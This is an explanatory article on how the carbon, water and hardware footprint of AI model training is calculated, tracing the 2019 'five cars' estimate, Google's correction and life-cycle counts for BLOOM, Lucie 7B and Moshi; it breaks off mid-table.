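# The environmental footprint of AI training: energy, hardware and the reporting rules behind the numbers

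## How the carbon footprint of training is calculated

The carbon footprint of an AI model is the greenhouse gas released by building and running it. Much of it comes from generating electricity for the computers, because many power stations burn coal or gas. Most of the rest comes from manufacturing the chips and servers. Researchers state the total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The calculation is a short multiplication, but published footprints for similar models can differ tenfold or more.

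During training, a program uses data to adjust a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, before anyone uses the model. A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions or work through problems step by step. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. It continues for as long as the model has users, and over a model's working life it can use as much energy as training or more, according to Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*. Besides the final training run, which produces the released model, developers use computing for experiments, failed runs and tuning that the public never sees. This additional computing is called development compute.

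### What draws power in a data center

Most training and inference takes place in data centers. The main computation runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Servers house these accelerators alongside ordinary processors and memory. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) describes one such server, which has eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and 1.5 terabytes of memory. It sits in a standard rack with a rear-door heat exchanger that takes in chilled water at 15.5 °C. A large training run uses hundreds of these servers, linked by network switches. Storage systems hold the data and the saved copies of the model. The building also contains cooling and power-conversion equipment, backup batteries and lights.

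Servers account for about 60% of electricity demand on average across modern data centers of all types, storage for about 5% and networking for up to 5%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Cooling's share varies most, from about 7% in the largest operators' efficient data centers to over 30% in less efficient company data centers.

### The formula and an invented example

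Operational emissions come from the electricity and fuel that run the hardware. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware and buildings. Most serious estimates of training compute the two separately and add them:

*Operational emissions = accelerator power × hours × server overhead × PUE × carbon intensity*

*Embodied emissions = GPU-hours × embodied emissions per GPU-hour*

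A GPU-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. Server overhead is a multiplier that accounts for the electricity used by the equipment around the accelerators, such as processors, memory and fans. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so at a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other losses add 20% to the computers' use. Carbon intensity is the grams or kilograms of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

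Suppose a developer runs 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, and each draws 600 watts on average. Over those 720 hours, the run takes 720,000 GPU-hours and the chips use 432 megawatt-hours (MWh). A server overhead of 1.5 raises this to 648 MWh, and a PUE of 1.2 raises it to about 778 MWh, so the chips account for 56% of the electricity. On a grid that emits 0.35 kg per kilowatt-hour, roughly the US average, the operational emissions are about 272 tonnes. At 0.013 kg per GPU-hour, the embodied emissions are about 9 tonnes, which brings the run's footprint to about 282 tonnes.

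These inputs are invented but realistic. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) uses the same formula for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The H100 accelerators drew around 600 watts in heavy use, and the other inputs were an overhead of 1.74, a PUE of 1.2, a grid carbon intensity of 0.332 kg and the same embodied rate of 0.013 kg.

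### Where each input comes from

Hours are the easy part, at least for the developer, whose job logs record them. Outsiders have to infer them or guess.

Power is harder to determine. The best source is a meter or the chip's own sensor, which Morrison and colleagues read at least several times a second. The common substitute is the chip's rated power, the manufacturer's figure for how much heat the cooling must remove under load. Actual draw depends on the work, and during one part of Olmo 3's post-training some accelerators drew only 130 to 220 watts because they sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for other machines to finish. Ratings also hide differences between machines. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) discusses measurements on two four-GPU servers, one with chips optimised for AI and the other with more general-purpose chips. Both servers are rated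 at 1,500 watts, so an estimate from ratings would give them the same energy use per hour of work. In the invented example, a developer who used a rating of 700 watts instead of the metered 600 would report 318 tonnes of operational emissions instead of 272.

Server overhead is seldom metered, and many older estimates left it out. A widely used value comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. It estimated that a server at peak load draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, and that switches and management machines add a further 14%. Together these give the 1.74 used in the Olmo 3 calculation. Epoch AI derived both figures from Nvidia's specifications for its newer GB200 systems and warned that real data centers may vary, so applying them to H100 servers is only a reasonable guess. Using 1.74 instead of 1.5 raises the example's totals to 902 MWh and 316 tonnes, while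 leaving out server overhead lowers them to 518 MWh and 181 tonnes.

PUE usually comes from the operator of the building. If the operator doesn't report it, people use an industry average. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts the average at 1.52 per facility but at 1.36 when weighted by facility size, and large new sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. Since large training runs tend to take place in large new facilities, 1.52 is probably too high for them. Using it would add 73 tonnes to the example.

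Carbon intensity affects the result more than anything else on the list. CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the documentation of a free program for tracking emissions, gives US state values from the Environmental Protection Agency that range from 24 grams per kilowatt-hour in Vermont to 893 in West Virginia, with 350 for the country. The invented run would emit about 19 tonnes in Vermont and 694 in West Virginia. Carbon intensity also changes over time, since a grid is cleaner when the wind blows. Published factors also differ in what they count. CodeCarbon's country values include the emissions from building power plants and supplying their fuel, while its values for Chinese provinces count only CO2, so a comparison across countries can be wrong even if the energy measurements are right.

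The embodied rate is the least certain number in the calculation. Researchers get it by amortisation, spreading a one-time impact over the hours, models or requests that benefit from it. The usual method, set out in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), divides the emissions from making the hardware by its lifetime in hours, then multiplies the result by the project's GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues assume a lifetime of four years. At 0.013 kg an hour, four years of continuous use come to about 456 kg per accelerator. If the owner scraps the chip after two years, the same 456 kg is spread over half as many hours, and the example's embodied emissions double to about 19 tonnes. The 456 kg is also uncertain, because Morrison and colleagues had no manufacturing data from the chipmakers and call their embodied figures rough approximations.

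An outsider without access to meters or logs has to combine several of these assumptions. Epoch AI did this for the whole industry, multiplying the rated power of AI chips by the number sold, and then by 2.5 to account for everything around them. It estimated about 30 gigawatts for chips sold as of 2025. This is a sensible way to estimate an industry's power demand at full load, but it would be less reliable for a single model because it would combine a guess about power with a guess about hours.

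### Measuring tools and calculators

Several free tools do this calculation. The simplest are web calculators such as the ML Emissions Calculator. The user enters the chip, hours and location, and the site multiplies the chip's rated power by the hours and a grid factor. CodeCarbon runs alongside the training program, samples the power of the processors, accelerators and memory every 15 seconds, and adds up the energy. Carbontracker also reads the chip's power sensor, and it predicts a run's total before the run finishes. The most direct way to check any of these tools is with a physical meter between the machine and the wall socket.

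Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared software estimates with readings from a cheap energy meter while running 50 image and language models on a workstation with one Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU. Both kinds of tool were off by up to 40%. The calculator, which assumed a constant 300 watts for the GPU, gave estimates that were too high for small models and too low for large ones; the highest average draw at the socket was 534 watts. CodeCarbon tracked the rises and falls well but always gave estimates that were too low, because no sensor reports the losses in the power supply or the draw of other components. Fischer tested only inference on a single desktop machine, so his percentages will not transfer to a training cluster. Estimates for a cluster will still miss those components, however, and the server overhead factor is meant to account for them.

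CodeCarbon's defaults can also distort its estimates. It assumes a PUE of 1.0, which means no energy goes to cooling, unless the user changes it. If it cannot read the GPU's sensor, it leaves the GPU out of the total. On machines without energy counters for the CPU, it estimates the CPU's energy use from load, and CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports errors of roughly −60% to +190% on the machines its developers profiled. When it has no location data, it uses a world average of 475 grams per kilowatt-hour without recording this in the output file. For a run in Vermont, that would overstate emissions about twentyfold. The program does not count embodied emissions.

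A single workload can therefore have several footprints. Mozafari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research*, modelled the training of a large language model on 512 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 24 days and compared three tools:

| Tool | Includes PUE | Includes embodied emissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeCarbon | No | No | 19.8 t |
| Green Algorithms | Yes | No | 22.5 t |
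| Mozafari and colleagues' calculator | Yes | Yes | 26.8 t |

The highest figure is 35% above the lowest, and Mozafari and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to what each tool includes. All three figures are based on a modelled workload, however, and Mozafari and colleagues assumed for their own figure that the accelerators drew 39.4% of their rated power on average. At full rated power, the operational part would be about 66 tonnes instead of 26, a larger change than any difference in the table. They ask researchers to publish the inputs along with the total: the hardware, whether the energy is measured or estimated, the PUE and its source, and the region and dates behind the grid factor.

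### Boundaries, scopes and contracts

A footprint's system boundary is the list of activities it includes. A narrow boundary includes only the electricity used in the final training run. The widest boundary is that of a life-cycle assessment, a standardised count of a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal. Bahi and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven phases: hardware manufacture, data center construction, training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), inference, the work of AI agents, and the scrapping of the machines. Reports with a narrow boundary often leave out development compute. If the developer in the example had spent another 720,000 GPU-hours on experiments under the same conditions, the footprint would be 563 tonnes, but 282 tonnes would still be the correct figure for the final run alone.

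Some studies count water as well as carbon, using water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water consumed per kilowatt-hour. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, multiplies WUE by the energy the computing equipment uses to estimate the water a facility takes in.

Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, for instance from gas turbines or diesel generators on its own site. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from its suppliers and customers, including the factories that made its chips. The same emissions can fall under different scopes for different companies. For example, emissions from a rented cluster's electricity are normally Scope 2 for the data center's operator and Scope 3 for the AI developer who rents it. A developer who rents all its computing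 hardware and reports only Scopes 1 and 2 can therefore leave out nearly all the emissions from a training run.

Scope 2 has two methods. Location-based accounting counts electricity at the average carbon intensity of the local grid. Market-based accounting counts it by the supply contracts and clean-energy certificates that the company has bought, so a company with enough of them can report zero, though critics dispute how far such purchases reduce what power stations burn. The choice changes the example a great deal:

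| Electricity in the invented example | Operational | Embodied | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid at 0.35 kg/kWh | 272 t | 9 t | 3% |
| Grid at 0.05 kg/kWh | 39 t | 9 t | 19% |
| Contracts set the electricity to zero | 0 t | 9 t | 100% |

The embodied emissions from hardware stay at about 9 tonnes in every case. They look negligible on an average American grid, but they make up the entire footprint when clean-energy contracts cover all the electricity used. A developer who counts its electricity as clean and leaves out hardware can therefore report a footprint of zero.

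### Why emissions count as a social harm

Emissions mostly harm people who did not cause them. In the example, the developer and the model's users benefit, while the CO2 spreads through the whole atmosphere and adds to heat, floods and crop losses for people who may never use the model, many of them not yet born. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, and the price of the product does not include it unless a government charges for carbon. One run of 282 tonnes adds very little to global warming, and nobody could trace a particular flood to it, but the small harms add up across all the runs and all the people they affect. Data centers also place burdens on people nearby. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports growing public opposition in some places over electricity prices, water and land, and in February 2026 communities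 in Johor, a Malaysian state with one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, protested against AI infrastructure's water use.

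## The "five cars" estimate of 2019 and Google's correction

One of the best-known claims about AI and the climate is that training a single model emits as much carbon as five cars do over their lifetimes. It comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), a paper from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The figure was an estimate for Google's automated search through thousands of model designs. The paper's estimates for training ordinary models were at least 400 times lower. In 2021, Google's researchers recalculated the search's emissions and got about 1/88 of the published figure. The models in this dispute date from 2017 to 2020, so these figures don't show what training emits today.

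### How the 2019 estimates worked

Strubell and colleagues wanted to show researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds translation and text-generating systems, how much money their experiments cost and how much carbon they emitted. Most of the models came from companies with far more hardware, so the three could not repeat the full training. They ran each model for up to a day, usually on a single Nvidia graphics card, and sampled the power draw of the card and the processor. To estimate the energy used in full training, they took the number of chips and the training hours from the models' original papers or developers. They then multiplied that energy by a PUE of 1.58, the 2018 average for data centers, and by 0.954 pounds (0.43 kg) of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the American average.

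Take the Transformer, the 2017 design from Google on which most language models still build. Its larger version had trained for 84 hours on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. Strubell and colleagues put the power of those chips, with processor and memory, at about 1,515 watts. That makes 127 kilowatt-hours, or 201 with the data center's overhead, and so 192 pounds of CO2e. Their other estimates came from the same arithmetic:

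| Activity | Pounds of CO2e | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Training the smaller Transformer | 26 | 12 kg |
| Training the larger Transformer | 192 | 87 kg |
| Training ELMo, a language model | 262 | 119 kg |
| Training BERT, Google's language model of 2018 | 1,438 | 652 kg |
| Six months of developing LISA | 78,468 | 36 t |
| Searching for a better Transformer design | 626,155 | 284 t |

"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" gave no carbon figure for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because the model was trained on TPUs and Google had not published how much power those chips drew.

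LISA, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences, was the team's own work from the year before. Training it once produced only 39 pounds of emissions. But according to its logs, the team ran 4,789 jobs over 172 days, which took 27 years of GPU time and produced about 2,000 times the emissions of a single run. This is probably the most solid result in the paper, since it came from complete records of a real project. It was also early evidence that development can use far more compute than the final run, though it got much less attention than the last line of the table.

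### The search for a better Transformer

That last line concerns neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good model design by generating many variants, training each for a while, dropping the weak ones and making new variants from the strong ones. Google's researchers used this method to improve the Transformer. Their program tried about 15,000 variants, and over 13,000 of them failed the first test. The search took 979 million training steps, each a single round of adjustments to a model's numbers. A full training run of the larger Transformer takes 300,000 steps, so the search took as many steps as about 3,260 full runs.

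The winning design, which Google named the Evolved Transformer, beat the previous record for English-to-German translation by 0.1 points on the standard quality score. Strubell and colleagues thought this was a poor return on computing that would cost an outside customer about $150,000.

Few groups could afford such a search, but a developer needs to run it only once for a type of problem, and anyone can then train the resulting design. Searches also became cheaper. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) describes one that cost about $1,250 on eight GPUs, while the Evolved Transformer's had used 200 TPUs. The older method was expensive because it trained many candidates from scratch.

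### How one search became "an AI model"

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traced how the claim spread. Strubell also co-wrote that paper, so this is partly a participant's account. One of the 2019 authors publicised the study by tweeting a table with the estimate. Many people shared the tweet, and news outlets reported the story.

The table was easy to misread. Under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", it lists emissions of 192 pounds for the larger Transformer and, on the next line, 626,155 pounds "w/ neural architecture search". Higher up, it puts a car's lifetime emissions, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds. Luccioni and colleagues argue that the paper's specialist readers had the background to understand what the estimate covered. Those readers probably did, but a layperson who saw only the table could reasonably conclude that training one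 model can emit as much as five cars do over their lifetimes.

MIT Technology Review (2019) ran the story on June 6 under a headline about "a single AI model". It called the study a life cycle assessment, although Strubell and colleagues had counted only electricity, not hardware manufacturing. The article did explain that the search was responsible for the huge figure, and that the highest-emitting model without it produced roughly 1,400 pounds. Some shorter reports left out that distinction. New Scientist's *Creating an AI can be five times worse for the planet* (2019) gave the footprint of "training a single AI" as up to 284 tonnes, and TechRadar attributed the same emissions to a single machine learning algorithm. The newsletter piece *AI's Steep Energy Cost* was also brief and opened with the five cars, but it gave the full range, starting at 26 pounds, and named the search as the cause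 of the top figure.

The claim became more politically significant in December 2020, when Google forced out Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Gebru and her co-authors cited the 2019 study on environmental costs. That month an AI researcher dropped the "can" used in the first headline, writing in The Conversation that, by some estimates, training "an AI model" emits as much as building and driving five cars.

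By then Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum had halved their estimate. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research* (2020), they took account of newer reports that Amazon's cloud got half its electricity from renewable sources, which lowered the estimate for the search to 313,078 pounds, or about two and a half cars. They also noted that Google's actual footprint was "not publicly available". The update did little to displace the original number.

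Scientists repeated the mistake as well. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, counted more than 1,000 papers that cited the 2019 study as a source on machine learning's emissions. Some mistook the search for a single training run of the Evolved Transformer, and so attributed over two million GPU-hours to training one model. Others extrapolated from the study to a future model that would emit as much as New York City does in a month.

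News articles were still repeating the claim in 2025. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 articles that Google News returned in April of that year for a search on ChatGPT's energy consumption, and nine said that training a large language model emits as much carbon as five cars.

### The correction, step by step

Critics had objected to the estimate early on. CleanTechnica's *No, Machine Learning Does Not Have A Huge Carbon Debt* (2019) pointed out that grid electricity in Washington State caused a tenth of the emissions it did in Wyoming, and that Google bought renewable power. The objection was sensible, but the local grid had almost nothing to do with the error.

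The full correction came in April 2021 from Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the researchers who had run the search. They found five differences between the 2019 assumptions and what had happened:

| Correction | Divide by | Emissions after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 284 t |
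| The search trained the smaller Transformer | 2.3 | 122 t |
| Each step processed an eighth as much text | 8 | 15.2 t |
| The search ran on TPUs, not P100 GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 t |
| The data center's PUE was 1.10, not 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 t |
| The electricity came from Georgia's grid | 1.0 | 3.2 t |

The first two corrections concern the search procedure. To save time and money, Google's program tested candidate designs on a small stand-in for the real task, and the researchers scaled up only the best ones afterwards. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every candidate was a full-size model, so they used the time per step of the larger Transformer, which is 2.3 times that of the smaller one. They also assumed that each step processed 32,768 pieces of text, which would take eight P100s, but the search used 4,096, which fit on one. Together these two mistakes made the estimate 18.7 times too high.

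The other three corrections concern where the search ran. Google's TPUs did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as the P100s in the estimate, and its Georgia data center used much less energy for cooling and other overheads than an average data center. The grid there emitted 0.431 kg per kilowatt-hour, almost exactly the American average. Together, these corrections amount to a factor of a little under 5, which multiplied by the factor of 18.7 gives the total of 88.

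Misreading the search was therefore by far the larger error. If Strubell and colleagues had understood the search but still assumed an average data center, they would have estimated 15 tonnes, about a quarter of a car's lifetime emissions. If they had misread the search but had perfect information about Google's machines, their estimate would have been about 60 tonnes, or roughly one car's lifetime emissions.

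The 2019 paper's figures for ordinary models were probably too low, although Google's case was that the paper had set emissions too high. For an ordinary run of the larger Transformer on P100s in an average data center, Patterson and colleagues got 136 kg, compared with 87 kg in the 2019 paper. They measured 296 watts per GPU, while Strubell and colleagues had estimated 189 watts, because they included equipment such as fans and network links.

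In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues wrote that training the Evolved Transformer once emits only 2.4 kg, so anyone who confused the search with a training run was wrong by a factor of 120,000. That confusion was a serious mistake, but the 2.4 kg figure depends on Google's wind-power contracts in Iowa. The 2021 paper puts the same run at 14.3 kg before counting those contracts, which makes the factor about 20,000.

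Patterson and colleagues at Google also argued that the search had saved carbon overall. Google used the Evolved Transformer for Meena, a chatbot, and they calculated that the better design avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions in training it, about 15 times what the search had emitted. This is a good argument for counting a search separately from the models that benefit from it. But the saving is real only if Google would otherwise have trained Meena to the same standard with the older design, and Patterson and colleagues acknowledged that more efficient training can also lead people to train more models.

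### The argument over unpublished data

Strubell answered the criticism in a Twitter thread about posts by Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division and a co-author of the correction. Strubell accepted that Google's numbers were "technically more correct" but attributed this primarily to proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of Google's data centers. The breakdown of the error does not support that explanation, because carbon intensity made no difference and Google's published paper on the search included the details of the stand-in task. Those details were hard to find, though. Patterson and colleagues conceded that the necessary information was scattered over several subsections, and in 2022 they called the faulty estimates understandable.

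Strubell has a better case on another missing number, the TPU's power draw. The 2019 paper contains two calculations of the search's computing time, the mistaken 274,120 hours on eight P100s and 32,623 hours on a single TPU. The second is almost exactly what Google later reported. Strubell and colleagues left the TPU's carbon column blank because they did not know how much power the chip drew. The 2021 paper gives its rated power as 280 watts. With that number, and the same average data center and grid as before, the TPU calculation comes to about 6 tonnes. If Google had published the rating in time, Strubell and colleagues would have had estimates of 6 tonnes and 284 tonnes for the same search, and might well have found the mistake themselves.

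The correction also came from a company with an interest in the answer. Patterson (2021), in the Google blog post *How we're minimizing AI's carbon footprint*, wrote that developing the Evolved Transformer had emitted "nearly 100 times less" than a widely cited estimate. Kahn (2021), in the Fortune article *A.I.'s carbon footprint is big, but easy to reduce, Google researchers say*, noted that Gebru and her supporters blamed Dean for his role in forcing her out. Outsiders could not check the 208 watts that Google measured for each TPU during the search, but they could check the factor of 18.7 against published papers, and that factor alone removes about 95% of the original estimate. Google's interest is a reason for caution about the difference between 15 tonnes and 3, but hardly for returning to the original 284 tonnes.

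In the thread, Strubell also accused Dean and Patterson of using their seniority against a junior researcher, and said that dealing with them was part of the reason for leaving a part-time job at Google. Strubell argued, too, that repeated attacks on an old estimate drew attention away from newer and much larger models. The electricity figures support that last complaint. The search used 7.5 MWh, while machine learning at Google used 1.5 to 2.3 million MWh in 2020, by Strubell's calculation from the company's own data. That is at least 200,000 times as much. Correcting the estimate for the search was worthwhile, but it reveals very little about AI's total harm to the climate.

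Luccioni and colleagues argue that overestimates also harm AI companies by giving them a worse reputation than the facts justify. This makes the companies even less willing to publish data, so outsiders have to guess again.

### GPT-3 and the 552 tonnes

Patterson and colleagues thank Strubell for suggesting that they include five recent large models in their correction. One was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Their estimate that training it used 1,287 MWh of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2e became the next standard figure.

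OpenAI had published the amount of arithmetic in the training run, 3.14 × 10²³ operations. It told Patterson and colleagues that each of its Nvidia V100 GPUs performed 24.6 trillion operations per second and drew 330 watts, and that the data center's PUE was 1.10. The rest is multiplication:

*3.14 × 10²³ operations ÷ 24.6 trillion per second = 3.546 million GPU-hours*

*3.546 million GPU-hours × 0.330 kW × 1.10 = 1,287 MWh*

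*1,287 MWh × 0.429 kg per kWh = 552 tonnes*

Many accounts add that the run took 14.8 days on 10,000 GPUs. The number of GPUs came from an Nvidia press release, and it doesn't affect the result, because a tenth as many would have needed ten times as long.

The energy figure is fairly reliable because most of its inputs came from the developer. The weakest input may be the 330 watts, which Patterson and colleagues treat as the power of a GPU plus its share of the server. That is only 10% above the chip's own rating of 300 watts, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for recent servers adds 53% to the power of the GPUs. If OpenAI's measurement left out some of the equipment, the true energy use was higher.

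The carbon figure is weaker because Patterson and colleagues had no local value for Microsoft's data center and used the American average of 0.429 kg per kilowatt-hour. With the state values in CodeCarbon's documentation, the same electricity would have caused about 31 tonnes of emissions in Vermont and 1,149 in West Virginia. The 552 tonnes also cover only the final training run, leaving out earlier experiments, hardware manufacturing and all later use.

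Reports of the number rarely included these qualifications. When the paper came out, Kahn compared the 552 tonnes to driving 120 cars for a year. Two years later, an essay that Scientific American reprinted gave 123 cars. Both comparisons use a year of driving, while the "five cars" claim used cars' lifetime emissions. GPT-3's total equals the lifetime emissions of nearly ten cars.

So the final training run of one model emitted almost twice as much as the discredited estimate for the search. Luccioni and colleagues cite higher figures for later model families: 1,248 tonnes for Gemma, as reported by Google, and 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, as reported by Meta. As a general estimate for training, "five cars" is still far too high for the small models that most researchers train and is now far too low for the largest ones.

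GPT-3 remained the usual comparison partly because developers published so little about its successors. The footprint of creating ChatGPT was not public, so the essay in Scientific American used GPT-3 as the nearest substitute. Other researchers also based their estimates of AI's water use on GPT-3. The essay compared GPT-3 with BLOOM, an open model of similar size, which it put at 433 MWh and 30 tonnes. On these figures, GPT-3 used three times as much electricity but caused 18 times the emissions. Nearly all of the remaining sixfold difference comes from the carbon intensity of the grid, which was an assumption for GPT-3.

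## Life-cycle counts of the open models BLOOM and Lucie

The 30 tonnes for BLOOM is one of several published figures for the same training run, which range from 25 to 220 tonnes. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters (a model's internal numbers). BigScience, a year-long project of more than a thousand researchers, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023), first released in November 2022, was the earliest attempt to count hardware manufacturing and later use for a large language model as well as the electricity for training it. Two similar studies from 2026 cover smaller French models, the language model Lucie 7B and the speech model Moshi. All three models were trained on France's low-carbon grid, which keeps their totals small and makes the hardware a large part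 of them.

### How BLOOM's total doubled

BLOOM's training run took 118 days on an average of 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 1.08 million GPU-hours. Luccioni and colleagues could not track power throughout the run, so they multiplied the hours by the chip's rated 400 watts, reasoning that the chips were almost fully busy, and got 433 MWh. At 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, the value they used for the French grid, the emissions are 24.7 tonnes. Multiplying by Jean Zay's PUE of 1.2 gives about 30 tonnes.

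A supercomputer also draws power when its chips are idle. Luccioni and colleagues measured how much on the part of Jean Zay that had trained BLOOM. With the servers off and only the network, storage and cooling running, it drew 27 kilowatts. Turning the servers on without giving them any work added 64 kilowatts, and training added another 109. So 91 of the 200 kilowatts, or 46%, went to keeping the system ready. Over the whole run, this idle power adds 257 MWh and 14.6 tonnes. The PUE adds only 5 tonnes because it leaves out what idle servers draw.

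"Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model" counts 2,500 kg of CO2e for manufacturing each server, based on the manufacturer's figure for a similar machine, and 150 kg for each GPU, an outside estimate it treats as a lower bound. The supercomputer's operator expected to keep the machines for six years and use them 85% of the time, or about 44,700 hours. Spread over those hours, the manufacturing emissions come to 56 grams per server-hour plus 3 grams per GPU-hour.

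| Layer | Basis | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active computation | Rated chip power | 433 MWh | 24.7 t |
| Idle power | Measured | 257 MWh | 14.6 t |
| Making servers and GPUs | Similar hardware, outside estimates | | 11.2 t |
| Total | | 690 MWh | 50.5 t |

The first two layers overlap because a chip's rated power already includes its idle draw, which the second layer counts again. The measurements allow an estimate without this double counting. If the whole system drew 200 kilowatts throughout, the run used about 564 MWh, which would have emitted 32 tonnes instead of 39. The full footprint would then be about 43 tonnes, still 75% above the usual narrow count, so idle power is still worth including.

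The 50.5 tonnes leave out the manufacture of network and cooling equipment, the disposal of the hardware, and BigScience's other experiments. Including those experiments would bring the total to about 124 tonnes.

Idle power use also adds to a model's footprint after training. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM on 16 rented GPUs for about 18 days, during which it answered an average of 558 requests an hour. Roughly three quarters of the electricity went to keeping the model in memory, ready for the next request. A busier service would spread that electricity over more requests.

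### Lucie 7B and a rate for each GPU-hour

OpenLLM-France, a publicly funded consortium, trained Lucie 7B on a newer part of Jean Zay with Nvidia H100 GPUs. Lucie has 7 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth as many as BLOOM. A life-cycle assessment from July 2026 puts its pretraining at 21.1 tonnes.

The count for Lucie starts with the annual footprint of the whole H100 section of the Jean Zay supercomputer, which is 417.5 tonnes. This figure combines operating data from the supercomputer's staff with estimates for making the equipment. Dividing it by the GPU-hours used that year gives 36.7 grams per GPU-hour. Lucie used 574,564 GPU-hours, about 5% of the year's total. Groupe Calcul (2026), a French network for scientific computing, describes this approach as the usual way to divide a computing centre's emissions among its users. One advantage is that it includes emissions from idle time between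 jobs, which a count based on active chips leaves out. But the rate depends on how busy the centre is, so Lucie's footprint would rise if other users left, even with no change to its training.

Manufacturing accounts for almost half of the 36.7 grams. The assessment spreads these emissions over a lifetime of 10 years for computing hardware, 9 for storage, 25 for the power supply and 20 for cooling. Ten years is long for AI hardware, and a five-year lifetime would double the share of the computing hardware's manufacturing emissions attributed to Lucie. The assessment does not test these lifetimes. It also relies on Nvidia's own figure of 164 kg per GPU, which covers only part of the manufacturing.

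*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, gave an earlier estimate of 12.85 tonnes for the same training, based on 500,000 GPU-hours at 25.7 grams per GPU-hour. The later count is 64% higher, mostly because it uses a higher rate.

Jean Zay's cooling uses warm water, which enters at 30 °C, so the site loses little to evaporation. The assessment reports a WUE of 0.07 litres per kilowatt-hour and about 76 cubic metres of water for Lucie's training. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the carbon count. Dividing the water total by the WUE gives about 1,090 MWh of electricity. If training used that much, the operational emissions of roughly 10.5 tonnes would mean the grid emitted about 10 grams per kilowatt-hour, far below the 57 grams in the BLOOM study. The water figure probably covers more equipment than the carbon figure.

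The site also sends 37% of its energy to a local heating network as waste heat, enough to heat about 1,500 homes. The assessment gives Lucie no credit for this, which is cautious because the saving depends on what would otherwise have heated the homes.

### What the French framework requires

The Lucie assessment follows the *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, a voluntary framework that AFNOR, France's standards body, published in June 2024. The framework applies life-cycle assessment to AI, and its basic unit is a system that serves a stated number of requests for a year. The impact is *ax + b + cy*, where *a* is the impact of one request, *x* the number of requests, *b* the impact of training and other fixed costs, *c* the impact of one retraining, and *y* the number of retrainings in the year.

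Several rules in AFNOR's *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), as described in its English summary, address weaknesses in earlier counts. Developers should include data collection and preparation and every training run, even failed ones. They should prefer power-meter readings to the chip's rated power, count idle as well as active power, and use the local grid's carbon intensity instead of the value in a supply contract. Among the environmental impacts, climate change and the depletion of minerals and metals come first, followed by water, acidification, fine particles and ionising radiation. Anyone who publishes a result should also state where the computing took place and whether an outside expert reviewed the count.

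Lucie's assessment meets only some of these requirements. It excludes use of the model, failed runs and earlier experiments. It gives figures for carbon and water but not for metals, and no outside reviewer has checked it. The text acknowledges these gaps and promises a fuller version. Still, a developer can follow the framework and publish a total that omits required items, so citing AFNOR in a report does not guarantee a complete count.

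### Moshi and the depletion of metals

Moshi is a model that listens and talks in real time. Kyutai, a privately funded research lab, developed it over nine months on a commercial cloud in Paris and gave outside researchers its training logs. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues used these logs to calculate the footprint of the whole project. The final training runs were less than 4% of the project. The researchers also had the figures for the language model Kyutai built Moshi on. The total was 3.26 million GPU-hours, 5.2 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 319 tonnes of CO2e, including 105 tonnes from making the hardware.

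They broke the manufacturing down by component and also estimated how much it depletes minerals and other non-renewable resources. They measured this depletion in kilograms of antimony equivalent, a unit that weights each resource by its scarcity relative to the metal antimony.

| Component | Emissions from manufacturing | Resource depletion (kg antimony equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 41.9 t | 1.38 |
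| Memory | 36.0 t | 1.99 |
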